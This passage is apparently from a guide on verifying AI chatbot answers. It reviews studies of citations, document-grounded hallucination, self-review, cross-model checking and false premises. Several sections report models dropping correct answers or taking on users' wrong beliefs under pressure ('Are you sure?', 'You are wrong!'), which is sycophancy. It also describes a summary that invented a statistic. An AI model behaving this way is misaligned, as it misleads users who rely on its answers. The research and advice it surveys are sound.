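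Opening every link in an AI answer is often impractical. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined 600 English-language answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each product's median was between 10 and 12 citations, and answers to questions about medication averaged 44 citations. At four minutes a page, reading 11 sources would take 44 minutes. Someone who wants to check such an answer has to choose the one or two claims that matter most and open the sources for those.

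### Whether an unopened citation is evidence

Relying on a citation without opening it can be reasonable. People usually do this with encyclopedias and scientific papers. Ding and colleagues argue that being able to check an answer can make it more credible even if the reader doesn't check. This reasoning works for chatbots only if answers with citations are more accurate, or if citations give developers a reason to make answers accurate.

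Whether citations indicate accuracy depends on how often a chatbot cites sources when it is wrong. The formula for a passed check applies here, with a citation counting as a pass. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and cites sources in 95% of its right answers. If it also cites sources in 90% of its wrong answers, a citation raises the chance that an answer is right from 90% to only 90.5%. If it cites sources in half of its wrong answers, the chance rises to 94.5%.

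The test of chatbots on daily news questions suggests that seeing a citation can add very little to the chance that an answer is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* reports that GPT-5 gave citations in 97.8% of its responses and was right 85% of the time. Even if every response without a citation was wrong, about 85% of the wrong answers had one. Responses with citations were therefore right at most 87% of the time, compared with 85% for all responses.

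Chatbots that cited more often were not clearly more accurate either. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate of the six tested, at 84.7%, but was right 93.7% of the time. The correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which was not statistically significant, though six chatbots are too few to rule out a real connection. The researchers also told all of them to cite their sources, which may have hidden differences that would appear in ordinary use.

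A citation can be more informative when the reader doesn't know whether the chatbot searched the web. For the woman in Leeds, a link to the government's tax page would suggest that the chatbot had found current information instead of relying on old training text. That inference is correct only if the chatbot searched before answering and used what it found.

The experiments don't show whether readers give citations too much weight. Researchers added the citations at random, which removed any connection with accuracy that citations may have in ordinary use. A participant who trusts a cited answer more may be applying a rule that works elsewhere. Seymour and colleagues suggest that their participants had learned to trust citations from academic papers, where the references are usually sound. Li and Aral also measured only a small increase in trust, which would be reasonable if citations are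 weak evidence.

The argument from accountability is that developers will take care over citations if someone might check them. This works only if enough people open the links, notice errors and report them, and if the developer has a reason to fix them. It could still work if people rarely open links. If they open one for 1% of 100 million answers, they have a million chances to notice an error.

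A footnote in a book is the same for every reader, so one person who finds a mistake can warn the rest. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, often with different citations, so nobody else may ever see a particular mistake. Accountability therefore depends on audits and complaints about the product as a whole. Citation audits suggest that developers have so far dealt mainly with the errors that are easiest to notice, such as broken links, and much less with unsupported claims.

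Seymour and colleagues doubt that citations can ever solve the problem of wrong answers, because a model can make the same kind of mistake in a citation as in the answer. They found that bad citations looked as plausible as errors in the main text. Their objection is strongest when the reader doesn't open the link. An unopened citation from a chatbot with web search is currently good evidence that a page on the subject exists, but much weaker evidence that the page supports the claim.

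## Having the model read or review a textbook, lesson or document

A user who doesn't want to depend on the sources a chatbot chooses can supply one instead. A student of the French Revolution might upload a textbook chapter and ask what, according to the chapter, caused the revolution. This is called grounding, and the student has good reason to believe the answer if the chapter is reliable and the model keeps to it. The student might also ask whether the chapter is accurate and suitable for a beginner. That answer depends mostly on what the model learned in training, because the chapter can't be used to confirm its own accuracy.

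### How a model answers from a supplied text

The software extracts the text from the file and adds it to the user's question, and the model processes both to generate an answer. Each model can process only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once. If a document is too long, the software usually splits it into passages and gives the model only those that seem to match the question best.

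Giving a model the text helps because it can reproduce a date from that text much more reliably than it can recall one that appeared once in training. But the model can still draw on its training, and nothing forces each sentence it writes to match the document. In the experiments on citations, models sometimes answered from training even when they had suitable documents.

Errors can also arise before the model generates anything. The software may lose a table or footnote when it extracts the text, or send the model the wrong passages. If the model never receives the passage about bread prices, its answer can accurately reflect the text it did receive and still leave out one of the chapter's main points.

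### What can still go wrong

Suppose the chapter gives four causes of the revolution and adds that historians disagree about the fourth. A summary might leave out the disagreement. It might merge two causes, such as bad harvests and the price of bread, so the student learns only three. Or it might add a cause the chapter never mentions.

The chapter can also contain errors that make the model's answer worse. If a misprint puts the fall of the Bastille in 1798, an answer faithful to the chapter will repeat the mistake. Without the chapter, the model would almost certainly give the correct year, 1789, because the date is famous.

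These errors need different checks. To find an added cause, the student can look in the chapter for each cause the summary lists. The summary doesn't show what it omits, so finding an omission means reading the chapter, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Comparing the summary with the chapter won't reveal the misprint, because it appears in both.

An added claim may be true and useful. Most historians might accept the fifth cause, for example. But it lacks the chapter's authority, and the reader can't tell from the summary which cause was added.

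Someone who knows how the original is organised can notice when a summary merges its points. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed an academic who checked ChatGPT's summary of a paper after seeing that it had combined two items from the paper's list. Another thought that a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors and went back to the original.

### How faithfully models use a text

Unfaithful summaries are an old problem. In the first large study of it, Maynez and colleagues found hallucinated content in more than 30% of machine-written summaries, according to *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026). They also found that faithfulness did not correlate with ROUGE, a common automatic measure of how closely a summary matches a reference summary, so a summary could score well and still contain invented content.

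Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on questions about supplied documents. Roig used templates to turn a database of made-up facts into documents, so every question had a known answer that was very unlikely to be in the models' training data. Some questions asked for a fact from one document, and others required combining facts from several. Trap questions asked about things the documents did not contain, and the right response was to point out that the information was missing.

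Given 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 English words), the best model invented answers to 1.19% of the trap questions. Other strong models did so for 5% to 7%, and the median model for about 25%. The table shows how this rate changed with the amount of text for five of the models, each at the settings where it invented the fewest answers.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
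|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

Most models invented more answers when given more text, and at 200,000 tokens none of the 11 models tested kept its rate of invented answers below 10%. GLM 4.6 went from one of the best to the worst, although it was designed to handle that much text. A student with a question about one chapter is therefore probably better off uploading only that chapter, if they know which one they need.

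A model could be good at finding facts but bad at recognising that one was missing. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about a single document, but in the same runs it invented answers to 53% of the trap questions, which asked about facts missing from the document. Many people would test a chatbot by asking about something they know is in the textbook, and this model would usually pass. They would learn more about its tendency to invent answers by asking about something they know is not in the textbook.

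Roig's questions that required combining documents come close to testing for omissions in summaries, which Roig did not measure, because overlooking one document can make a total or a list wrong. GLM 4.5 answered 96% of these questions correctly, compared with 98% of questions about single documents. For Qwen3 14B, a smaller model, the figures were 44% and 83%. When the text was longer, at 200,000 tokens, even the large Qwen3 Coder 480B answered only 61% of the combined-document questions correctly, compared with 82% of the single-document ones.

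The trap rates cover only questions that the document can't answer, so they are not overall error rates. If a textbook lacked the answers to one in ten of a student's questions, a model that invented answers to 25% of those would do so for 2.5% of all the questions. The test also left out the leading commercial models, and its template-based documents are more uniform than real textbooks. Roig works for an AI company, Kamiwaza AI, but released all the models' outputs so that others can check the results.

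Measuring the faithfulness of real summaries is harder because there is no database of correct answers. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how Vectara, an AI company, has tracked hallucinations in summaries since 2023, using a model trained to detect them. Its newer method, FaithJudge, gives a judging model several other summaries of the same text in which people have marked the hallucinations. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, the judge's verdicts are much closer to people's with these examples than without them. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare a summary with its source has no such examples, so they can expect a less reliable check.

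### An invented finding and who could notice it

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, the researcher Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. Claude said the paper proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had not studied memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. They had run poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol and analysed the poems to learn what participants knew and thought about environmental change. The summary also gave the wrong year of publication.

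Illingworth does not say whether he gave Claude the text of the paper or only its title. If he gave only the title, the answer was not grounded in the text, and the model may have had little more than a vague trace of the paper from training. If he supplied the text, the model reported a finding that was not in it. A user can avoid the first problem by attaching the document and checking that the chatbot has opened it.

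He noticed the error at once because he knew what the study was about. A reader new to the subject would not have been warned, and Illingworth thinks the precise figure made the sentence look checked. But a newcomer with a copy of the paper could have searched it for "27" and learned within seconds that the number wasn't there. Expertise mattered here mainly for noticing that something was wrong, so someone without it can still catch an invented number by routinely checking numbers, including those that don't look suspicious.

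Exaggerated claims are harder for a newcomer to catch. Illingworth says that chatbots have almost stopped giving him invented references, and that the usual problem now is summaries that overstate their source. A summary may turn a correlation into a cause or present a limitation as a main finding. Searching the paper for the summary's key words won't help much, because they all appear there. The reader has to understand what kind of study it was and what it could establish.

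Illingworth describes a 2025 study that compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals. For 100 medical articles, summaries by three of the models were nearly five times as likely as expert summaries to contain broad generalisations. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones, though the Claude models stayed close to the texts. A summary can therefore mislead without inventing facts, for example by omitting that a treatment was tested only on older men.

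Illingworth cites a 2026 study of six models and 100 scientific articles that found adding safeguards to the prompt can reduce unjustified claims about causes. In his own prompt, he asks the chatbot to point out where it has described a correlation as a cause. He also opens the source to check each figure, which he says takes about two minutes, or perhaps ten if he reads around it.

People seem to check summaries least when they know least about the original. Four of the academics in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues used chatbots to summarise papers. When they knew a paper, they checked parts of the summary, for instance if something clashed with what they remembered. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, partly because they thought chatbots were good at summarising. Four people are too few to establish a general pattern, but readers who check only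 when something looks wrong may miss errors in summaries of papers they don't know.

Graduate students who used models for research in an astronomy class give similar warnings in *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026). They advise always checking that a summary matches the study it describes, and taking extra care outside one's own field, where it is harder to examine a model's output critically.

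### Asking the model to judge a textbook or lesson

When a user asks whether a textbook is accurate, the model has to compare its claims with something else, usually what it learned in training or what it finds online. It is likely to catch claims that contradict each other or a famous fact, such as a misprinted date for the fall of the Bastille, but less likely to catch a wrong figure for a small town's population in 1789.

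The usefulness of the model's objections also depends on how good the material is. Suppose a model flags 60% of wrong claims and 2% of right ones. The table applies these rates to a carefully edited textbook and a series of unreviewed videos, each making 1,000 claims. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Edited textbook | Unreviewed videos |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 5 | 100 |
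| Wrong claims that the model flags | 3 | 60 |
| Right claims that the model flags | 20 | 18 |
| Chance that a flagged claim is wrong | 3/23, about 13% | 60/78, about 77% |
| Wrong claims that the model misses | 2 | 40 |

The same model would be useful for reviewing the videos but would review the textbook poorly. A student who believed every objection to the textbook would reject 20 correct claims to avoid three errors. A teacher could discard most of the false alarms quickly and might think it worth reading 23 objections to find three real mistakes. Most of the objections to the videos would be right, but 40 errors would remain, so the videos still wouldn't be safe to rely on. In either case, the model is more likely to miss an error that many textbooks share, since that error is probably common in its training text.

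Whether a lesson is suitable depends on the learner. A model given only the lesson can judge whether the sentences are long or the terms advanced, but not whether this student has already covered fractions, so the user has to supply that information. Many learners are used to doing so. *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026) found that 46 students, when asked about their usual strategies, mentioned giving the model detailed context, more than mentioned any other strategy. Seven mentioned having the model ask them for the information it needed, which might work well here because a beginner may not know what is relevant. The students were describing how they use models to learn in general, so these figures don't show that anyone had a model review a lesson.

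If the software gives the model only a video's transcript, the model can't review what the video shows, such as a mislabeled diagram or a demonstration that the camera doesn't capture properly. The user should find out whether the model received the pictures as well as the words.

Learners also use educational material to check the model's answers. Zhou's students used their textbooks, and one person Anthropic interviewed used gardening videos. Some of the computing students used answer keys or other outside sources.

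Combining the two habits can make checking circular. Suppose a student asks a chatbot which of five videos on photosynthesis is the most accurate, then uses that video to check the chatbot's explanations. The chatbot probably chose a video that agrees with its training. If both are wrong about the same point, the student will take their agreement as confirmation. A video the student's teacher recommended would be a better check because the chatbot had no part in choosing it.

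A user can avoid some of these problems by grounding the review in a trusted text. A teacher could supply the official syllabus with the lesson and ask which required topics the lesson leaves out, or supply a trusted textbook and ask where the two disagree. The standard then comes from that text, and the teacher can look up each difference the model reports. The model may still miss or invent differences, as with any answer from supplied documents, and this doesn't help a user who has no trusted text.

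### Laboratory novices who had models and videos

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial that recorded which resources people used while learning a practical skill (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave laboratory tasks to 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

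The participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used models more than any single website. They made fewer internet searches than the other group but still watched videos often. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and the model users rated it above every individual model. That comparison may understate how helpful the models were, because people who found them useful could split their votes among three companies' products. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach hands-on skills better than text does.

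Between weeks 2 and 8, the model users became less convinced that models were helping them, while the other group became more convinced that models would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so the researchers attribute the model users' loss of confidence to the models' limitations and not to the difficulty of the work. The model users' lower opinion was closer to the trial's main result, in which 5.2% of them completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Models may still have helped somewhat, because the people who had them tended to get further through each task.

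The models often gave wrong details for one task. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to think of the right follow-up question. They had given all participants four hours of training on language models, including ways to reduce hallucinations. They recorded the chats and searches, but do not report how participants checked answers they doubted. The heavy use of videos could mean that participants were checking the models' advice, or that they just wanted to watch someone do the work.

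Finding this out would take a lot of reading. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers says that one challenge for such studies is going through hundreds of pages to find where models gave wrong advice. The post also suggests that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, 40% of the participants who used a model never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped the model work out what had gone wrong.

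*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a separate study with computer-based tasks, reports that 83.1% of the novices who had models tried to verify what the models told them, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. These figures count people, not answers, so they don't show how often anyone checked or how many errors they caught. On many of the tests, the novices did worse with the models than the models did alone. The researchers think this may be partly because novices judged poorly when to rely on the models, which would mean that some doubted right answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

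## Asking a model to check an answer or its assumptions

Many of those novices had no trusted text to compare an answer with and knew too little to judge it themselves. Someone in that position can still ask the same model to review the answer, in the same conversation or a new one, or ask a different model. Each option after the first makes the review more independent of the original answer and removes some of the reasons it might repeat a mistake.

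| Reviewer | What it works from | Mistakes it is likely to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | The question, the first answer with its working, and the user's doubts | Errors from training and from earlier in the conversation |
| Fresh copy | What the user pastes in | Errors from training |
| Different model | What the user pastes in | Errors common to both models' training text |

Suppose the woman in Leeds first gave the wrong year for her share sale, and the chatbot kept using it after she corrected herself. A fresh copy of the model that receives only the right year can't repeat that mistake, but it may well repeat an outdated tax rate learned in training. A different model may do the same.

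### What happens after "Are you sure?"

TELUS Digital (2026) polled 1,000 American adults who use AI assistants. Three in five had responded to an answer with something like "Are you sure?" at least a few times, but only 14% of the whole sample said an assistant had changed its answer. Of those, 25% thought the new answer was more accurate, 8% thought it was less accurate, and the rest noticed no difference or couldn't tell which was right.

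The company sells training data and model evaluation, and recommends both in its press release as the way to make AI reliable. One of its directors also says in the release that checking AI against other sources does not reliably improve accuracy, but neither the poll nor the company's own test measured whether it does.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026), both of TELUS Digital, gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions and replied to each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" They marked the answers by hand without knowing which model had produced them.

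| Model | Wrong answers fixed after "Are you sure?" | Right answers overturned after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers fixed after "You are wrong!" | Right answers overturned after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 of 31 | 2 of 169 | 11 of 31 | 14 of 169 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 69 | 9 of 131 | 11 of 69 | 93 of 131 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 67 | 72 of 133 | 11 of 67 | 30 of 133 |
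| Llama 4 Scout | 12 of 127 | 6 of 73 | 18 of 127 | 14 of 73 |

When challenged with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", the models kept most wrong answers. They differed mainly in how many right answers they abandoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned few after "Are you sure?" but 71% after "You are wrong!" GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half after "Are you sure?" and fewer after "You are wrong!", which is strange enough that someone should repeat the test. Saadat and Nemzer labelled each reply to a challenge either correct or incorrect, so a reply that gave no clear answer may have counted as a reversal.

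Academic researchers have found smaller effects from just asking "Are you sure?" In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked this, and 15% to 34% when given a false counter-claim. Older models changed their answers more. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that ten models reversed 46% of their answers on average when asked "are you sure?" The two studies used different tasks, so comparing their figures doesn't show how much models have improved.

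When a model changes its answer after being challenged, the change is sometimes a correction. *PARROT* (2025) describes SycEval, a test that challenged models with increasingly forceful rebuttals on maths and medical questions. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

"Are you sure?" suggests that the user is unhappy with an answer but gives no evidence about it. Researchers call a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what a user seems to want *sycophancy*, and much of it seems to come from post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared older open models before and after that stage. When asked "Are you sure?", the pretrained versions mostly gave up a fifth or less of their correct answers, and almost none of those they were most certain of. The released versions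 gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least certain of, and 6% to 52% of those they were most certain of. Human raters may be partly responsible, as Saadat and Nemzer cite 2023 Anthropic research in which raters sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one.

### When a challenge does more good than harm

Whether a challenge improves accuracy depends on how often the first answer is right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule. Let *p* again be the chance that the first answer is right, *w* the share of wrong answers that the challenge fixes, and *r* the share of right answers that it overturns. The challenge changes accuracy by (1 − *p*)·*w* − *p*·*r*, so it helps only if

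*p* < *w* / (*w* + *r*)

If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, asking it to check its answers improves its accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than nine times the share of right answers it overturns. In the TELUS Digital test, only Gemini 3 Pro met that condition when asked "Are you sure?" It fixed 23% of its wrong answers and overturned 1% of its right ones.

Lee tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions, replying to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The results depended heavily on how much the model could write before answering again. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B fixed 12% of its wrong answers and overturned 8% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43% and overturned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

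Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first, below its break-even point of 76%, so the challenge raised its accuracy. If it had started at 90% and had still fixed wrong answers and overturned right ones at the same rates, the challenge would have lowered its accuracy by about 8 points. But those rates vary with the questions. On an easier set, where it started at 86%, it fixed half of its wrong answers and overturned fewer than 4% of its right ones, so the challenge still helped.

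A model's apology is weak evidence that its first answer was wrong. OLMo-2 7B, another of the models Lee tested, opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it kept about 80% of its correct answers.

A reply to a challenge is more informative when it shows new working. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged eleven commercial models and compared each reply with the one the model gave without the challenge. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. It showed calculations in 15% of its replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% after most of the polite challenges. Roughly nine in ten of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing new working, and when the user stated the opposite view, it gave up right answers more often than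 wrong ones.

Huang and Zhang also found that a model can resist one kind of challenge and yield to another. On moral questions, when a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without the challenge. When the user expressed mild doubt, the increase was 5 points. Across ten of the models, the ranking by how much they yielded to stated opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking by how much they yielded to expressions of doubt. A chatbot that keeps its answers after "Are you sure?" may therefore still change them after "I think the rate is 10%".

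Developers have published guidelines asking models to stand by correct answers and admit mistakes. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to change their stance solely to agree with a user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls for honest opinions, even unwelcome ones, and openness about errors.

Getting models to keep right answers and correct wrong ones has been difficult. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The two aims can also conflict. Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity until it stopped giving up right answers, but it then left nearly all of its wrong ones uncorrected. Telling the model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect. The model had little or no room to reason in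 these two tests, and other results in the study suggest that the conflict is weaker when a model can finish its reasoning.

### Asking the model to rework the problem

A user can ask the model to solve the problem again from the beginning, test each claim separately, or check that the result satisfies the original conditions. These requests apply less pressure because none of them implies that the answer is wrong.

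In 2023 a team led by Jie Huang found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct themselves. Some earlier successes had depended on feedback about which answers were wrong, and ordinary users don't have that feedback.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) argue that the result of asking a model to check its answer depends on the task. They asked five models to review and revise their own answers. The problems included logic puzzles, in which a model has to find values that satisfy a list of conditions, and the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The table shows the share of all questions on which a revision fixed a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

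| Model | Puzzles fixed | Puzzles spoiled | BBEH fixed | BBEH spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0% | 0% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

On the puzzles, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and rarely made a right answer wrong. A puzzle solution is easier to test than to find, because testing only requires putting the values into each condition. On BBEH, two of the five models were slightly less accurate after revision. Stav and colleagues compared only first and revised answers, so solving each problem twice from scratch might have helped as much.

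Asking a model to revise its answer can also lead it to make changes for no good reason. In a study using the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse than before. Telling the model to keep its answer if it finds nothing wrong seems sensible, though the study did not test this.

An outdated tax rate is hard to catch by asking a model to check its answer, because a model that repeats the calculation with the old rate will get the same wrong bill. Asking it to test each claim at least draws attention to the rate. Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 method, does this by having the model write fact-checking questions about its own answer. These questions are more useful if the model looks up the answers on the web.

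### Giving the answer to a fresh copy

A fresh copy of the model doesn't receive the user's complaints or the first answer's working unless the user pastes them in. The working can make a mistake harder to correct. In a small experiment, Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a wrong answer as if the model had written it earlier. Expressing doubt was much less likely to change the answer when it came with a faulty step-by-step calculation than when it stood alone. Follow-up tests did not consistently show this effect.

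Models may also treat their own reasoning differently from other text. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to check the work. GPT-4o caught the mistake 40% of the time. When the researchers repeated the same step in a user's message, it caught the mistake 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%.

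But repeating the step showed the model where to look. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models could repair an error when given its location but could not find it themselves. A user who doesn't know which step is wrong can't quote it. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the planted mistake, so the repetition made errors more visible without making final answers more accurate.

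Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found little benefit from having a model check its work in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. It found 28% of the errors on average when reviewing in the same conversation and 27% in a new one. Reviews in a new conversation raised fewer false alarms, but their overall score was not significantly better.

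The first version of an earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), reported a clear advantage for reviews by a fresh copy of the model, but that advantage turned out to come from one of three runs. Song also discarded a run of same-conversation reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. After these corrections, the one remaining difference was that a second review in the same conversation found fewer errors and raised more false alarms than a review by a fresh copy. Even this result is tentative, because Song could not check the remaining records of Claude's reviews against its original outputs.

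A fresh copy of a model has the same training as the original, which probably limits what its check can add. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well open models judged whether answers to maths, logic and factual questions were correct. It measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all the answers together, which is the gain that the formula for a passed check describes. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged those of unrelated models. More capable models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

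The strongest models in the study gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they had already done most of the checking while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers by Qwen3 models but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If current reasoning models also check as they answer, asking them to double-check may help less than it once did.

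Users can also ask several fresh copies of a model the same question and see whether the answers match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 graduate students each had models answer the same hard questions 50 times. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of attempts in about three-quarters of cases, but that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

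GPT-4.1 is an old model, and most users ask easier questions, so the 48% doesn't apply to ordinary use. But the experiment shows that a model can make the same mistake consistently. Agreement was a better sign of accuracy on maths problems with a thousand possible answers, perhaps because wrong answers are less likely to match by chance.

### Asking a different model

In Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, ten accounts described using a second AI to check the first one's work. Song's experiment offers some support for the practice. A fresh copy of Claude and GPT-5.4, each reviewing the material once, together found 57% of the planted errors, while two fresh copies of Claude found 43%.

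GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors in nearly the same material, not significantly fewer than the mixed pair found. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker second model, was less useful. It found 20% to 24% of the errors per review, fewer than Claude found in its own work. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

A different model can also mark true statements as wrong. In 136 cases, the outside reviewers apparently flagged a real tool or feature as non-existent. Song suggests that differences in training data may be responsible. Similarly, a model whose training text predates the tax change might mark the current rate as wrong and recommend the old one.

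Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right if they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined results on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would have chosen the same option a third of the time by chance, but they did so 60% of the time. Errors matched more often when the models came from the same developer, and when both were more accurate.

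Models' errors can overlap even more in a specialised subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Taking the majority answer of 15 models gave 84.3% accuracy, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is right on 90% of questions with four options. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of questions and choose the same wrong option on a third of those, so an answer they agree on is right 99.6% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 5% of questions (an invented figure) and choose the same wrong option on 87% of those, an answer they agree on is right about 95% of the time. About one agreed answer in 20 is then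 wrong, instead of one in 250.

When models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the user knows which claim to look up but not which model to believe. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. Someone comparing several chatbots may therefore have the right answer on the screen and still need an outside source to recognise it.

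### Checking what a question or answer takes for granted

An answer can pass all of these checks even when the question rests on a false assumption. Suppose a man asks a chatbot, "Which London station does the direct train to Dublin leave from?" There is no direct train, because no rail tunnel crosses the Irish Sea, but the chatbot replies "Euston". If he asks whether it is sure, it may say yes, with some justification, because trains from Euston go to Holyhead, where travellers can take a ferry to Dublin.

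The *user's false premise* is that a direct train exists. He can uncover it by asking the model what his question assumes and whether each assumption is true. The model can probably answer this from its training because many travel pages describe the journey.

Suppose the chatbot then recommends the train to Holyhead and the ferry. This advice depends on the *model's unstated assumptions*, for example, that he would rather not fly, has no car with him and holds the right documents. The model can list these if he asks, but only he knows whether they are true.

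Taking the ferry will work only if the train arrives before boarding ends, the ferry sails, and he sets off early enough to reach the meeting by three. The model can help him identify these conditions, but he needs a current timetable and the weather forecast to find out whether they will be met.

If someone pastes the same question into a fresh copy of the model or a different model, any false premise in it remains. They could leave the premise out by asking, "How can I get from London to Dublin by rail?" *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites a study in which phrasing a user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed how sycophantic models were.

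When a model adopts a user's assumptions without questioning them, researchers call it *framing sycophancy* (*No Matter Who You Are*, 2026). Tests in which a user states a wrong belief give some idea of how often this happens. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, some questions included the sentence "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. The released models followed the suggestion on 12% to 52% of the questions they otherwise got right. These were older open models, and current commercial ones may do better.

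Models seem to catch many false claims when asked to look for them. When the prompt in Chen and colleagues' experiment asked for an audit, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out at least nine in ten of the wrong steps in a user's message. But a wrong sum is easier to detect than a false belief about trains, and these were different models, so we can't tell from the contrast how much asking helps.

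Chen and colleagues also tested whether models would adopt a wrong claim from outside their own reasoning. The models did so at most 3.3% of the time by default, but a single instruction to trust the claim without checking it removed this resistance. A user who writes "take it as given that there is a direct train" gives much the same instruction.

Missing conditions seem harder to find than false statements. Song planted one error of each of five types in every piece of material. The table gives the share of each type that reviewers found.

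| Planted error | Fresh copy of Claude | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | 48% | 58% |
| Internal contradiction | 37% | 53% |
| Failure to allow for the context of use | 13% | 26% |
| No way to recover if something goes wrong | 19% | 34% |
| Missing function | 19% | 21% |

The last three types are the closest to unstated assumptions and unmet conditions, and both reviewers missed most of them. Unlike a false statement, a missing safeguard leaves nothing in the text to question. Song asked for a general review, so the reviewers might have found more if asked specifically about assumptions.

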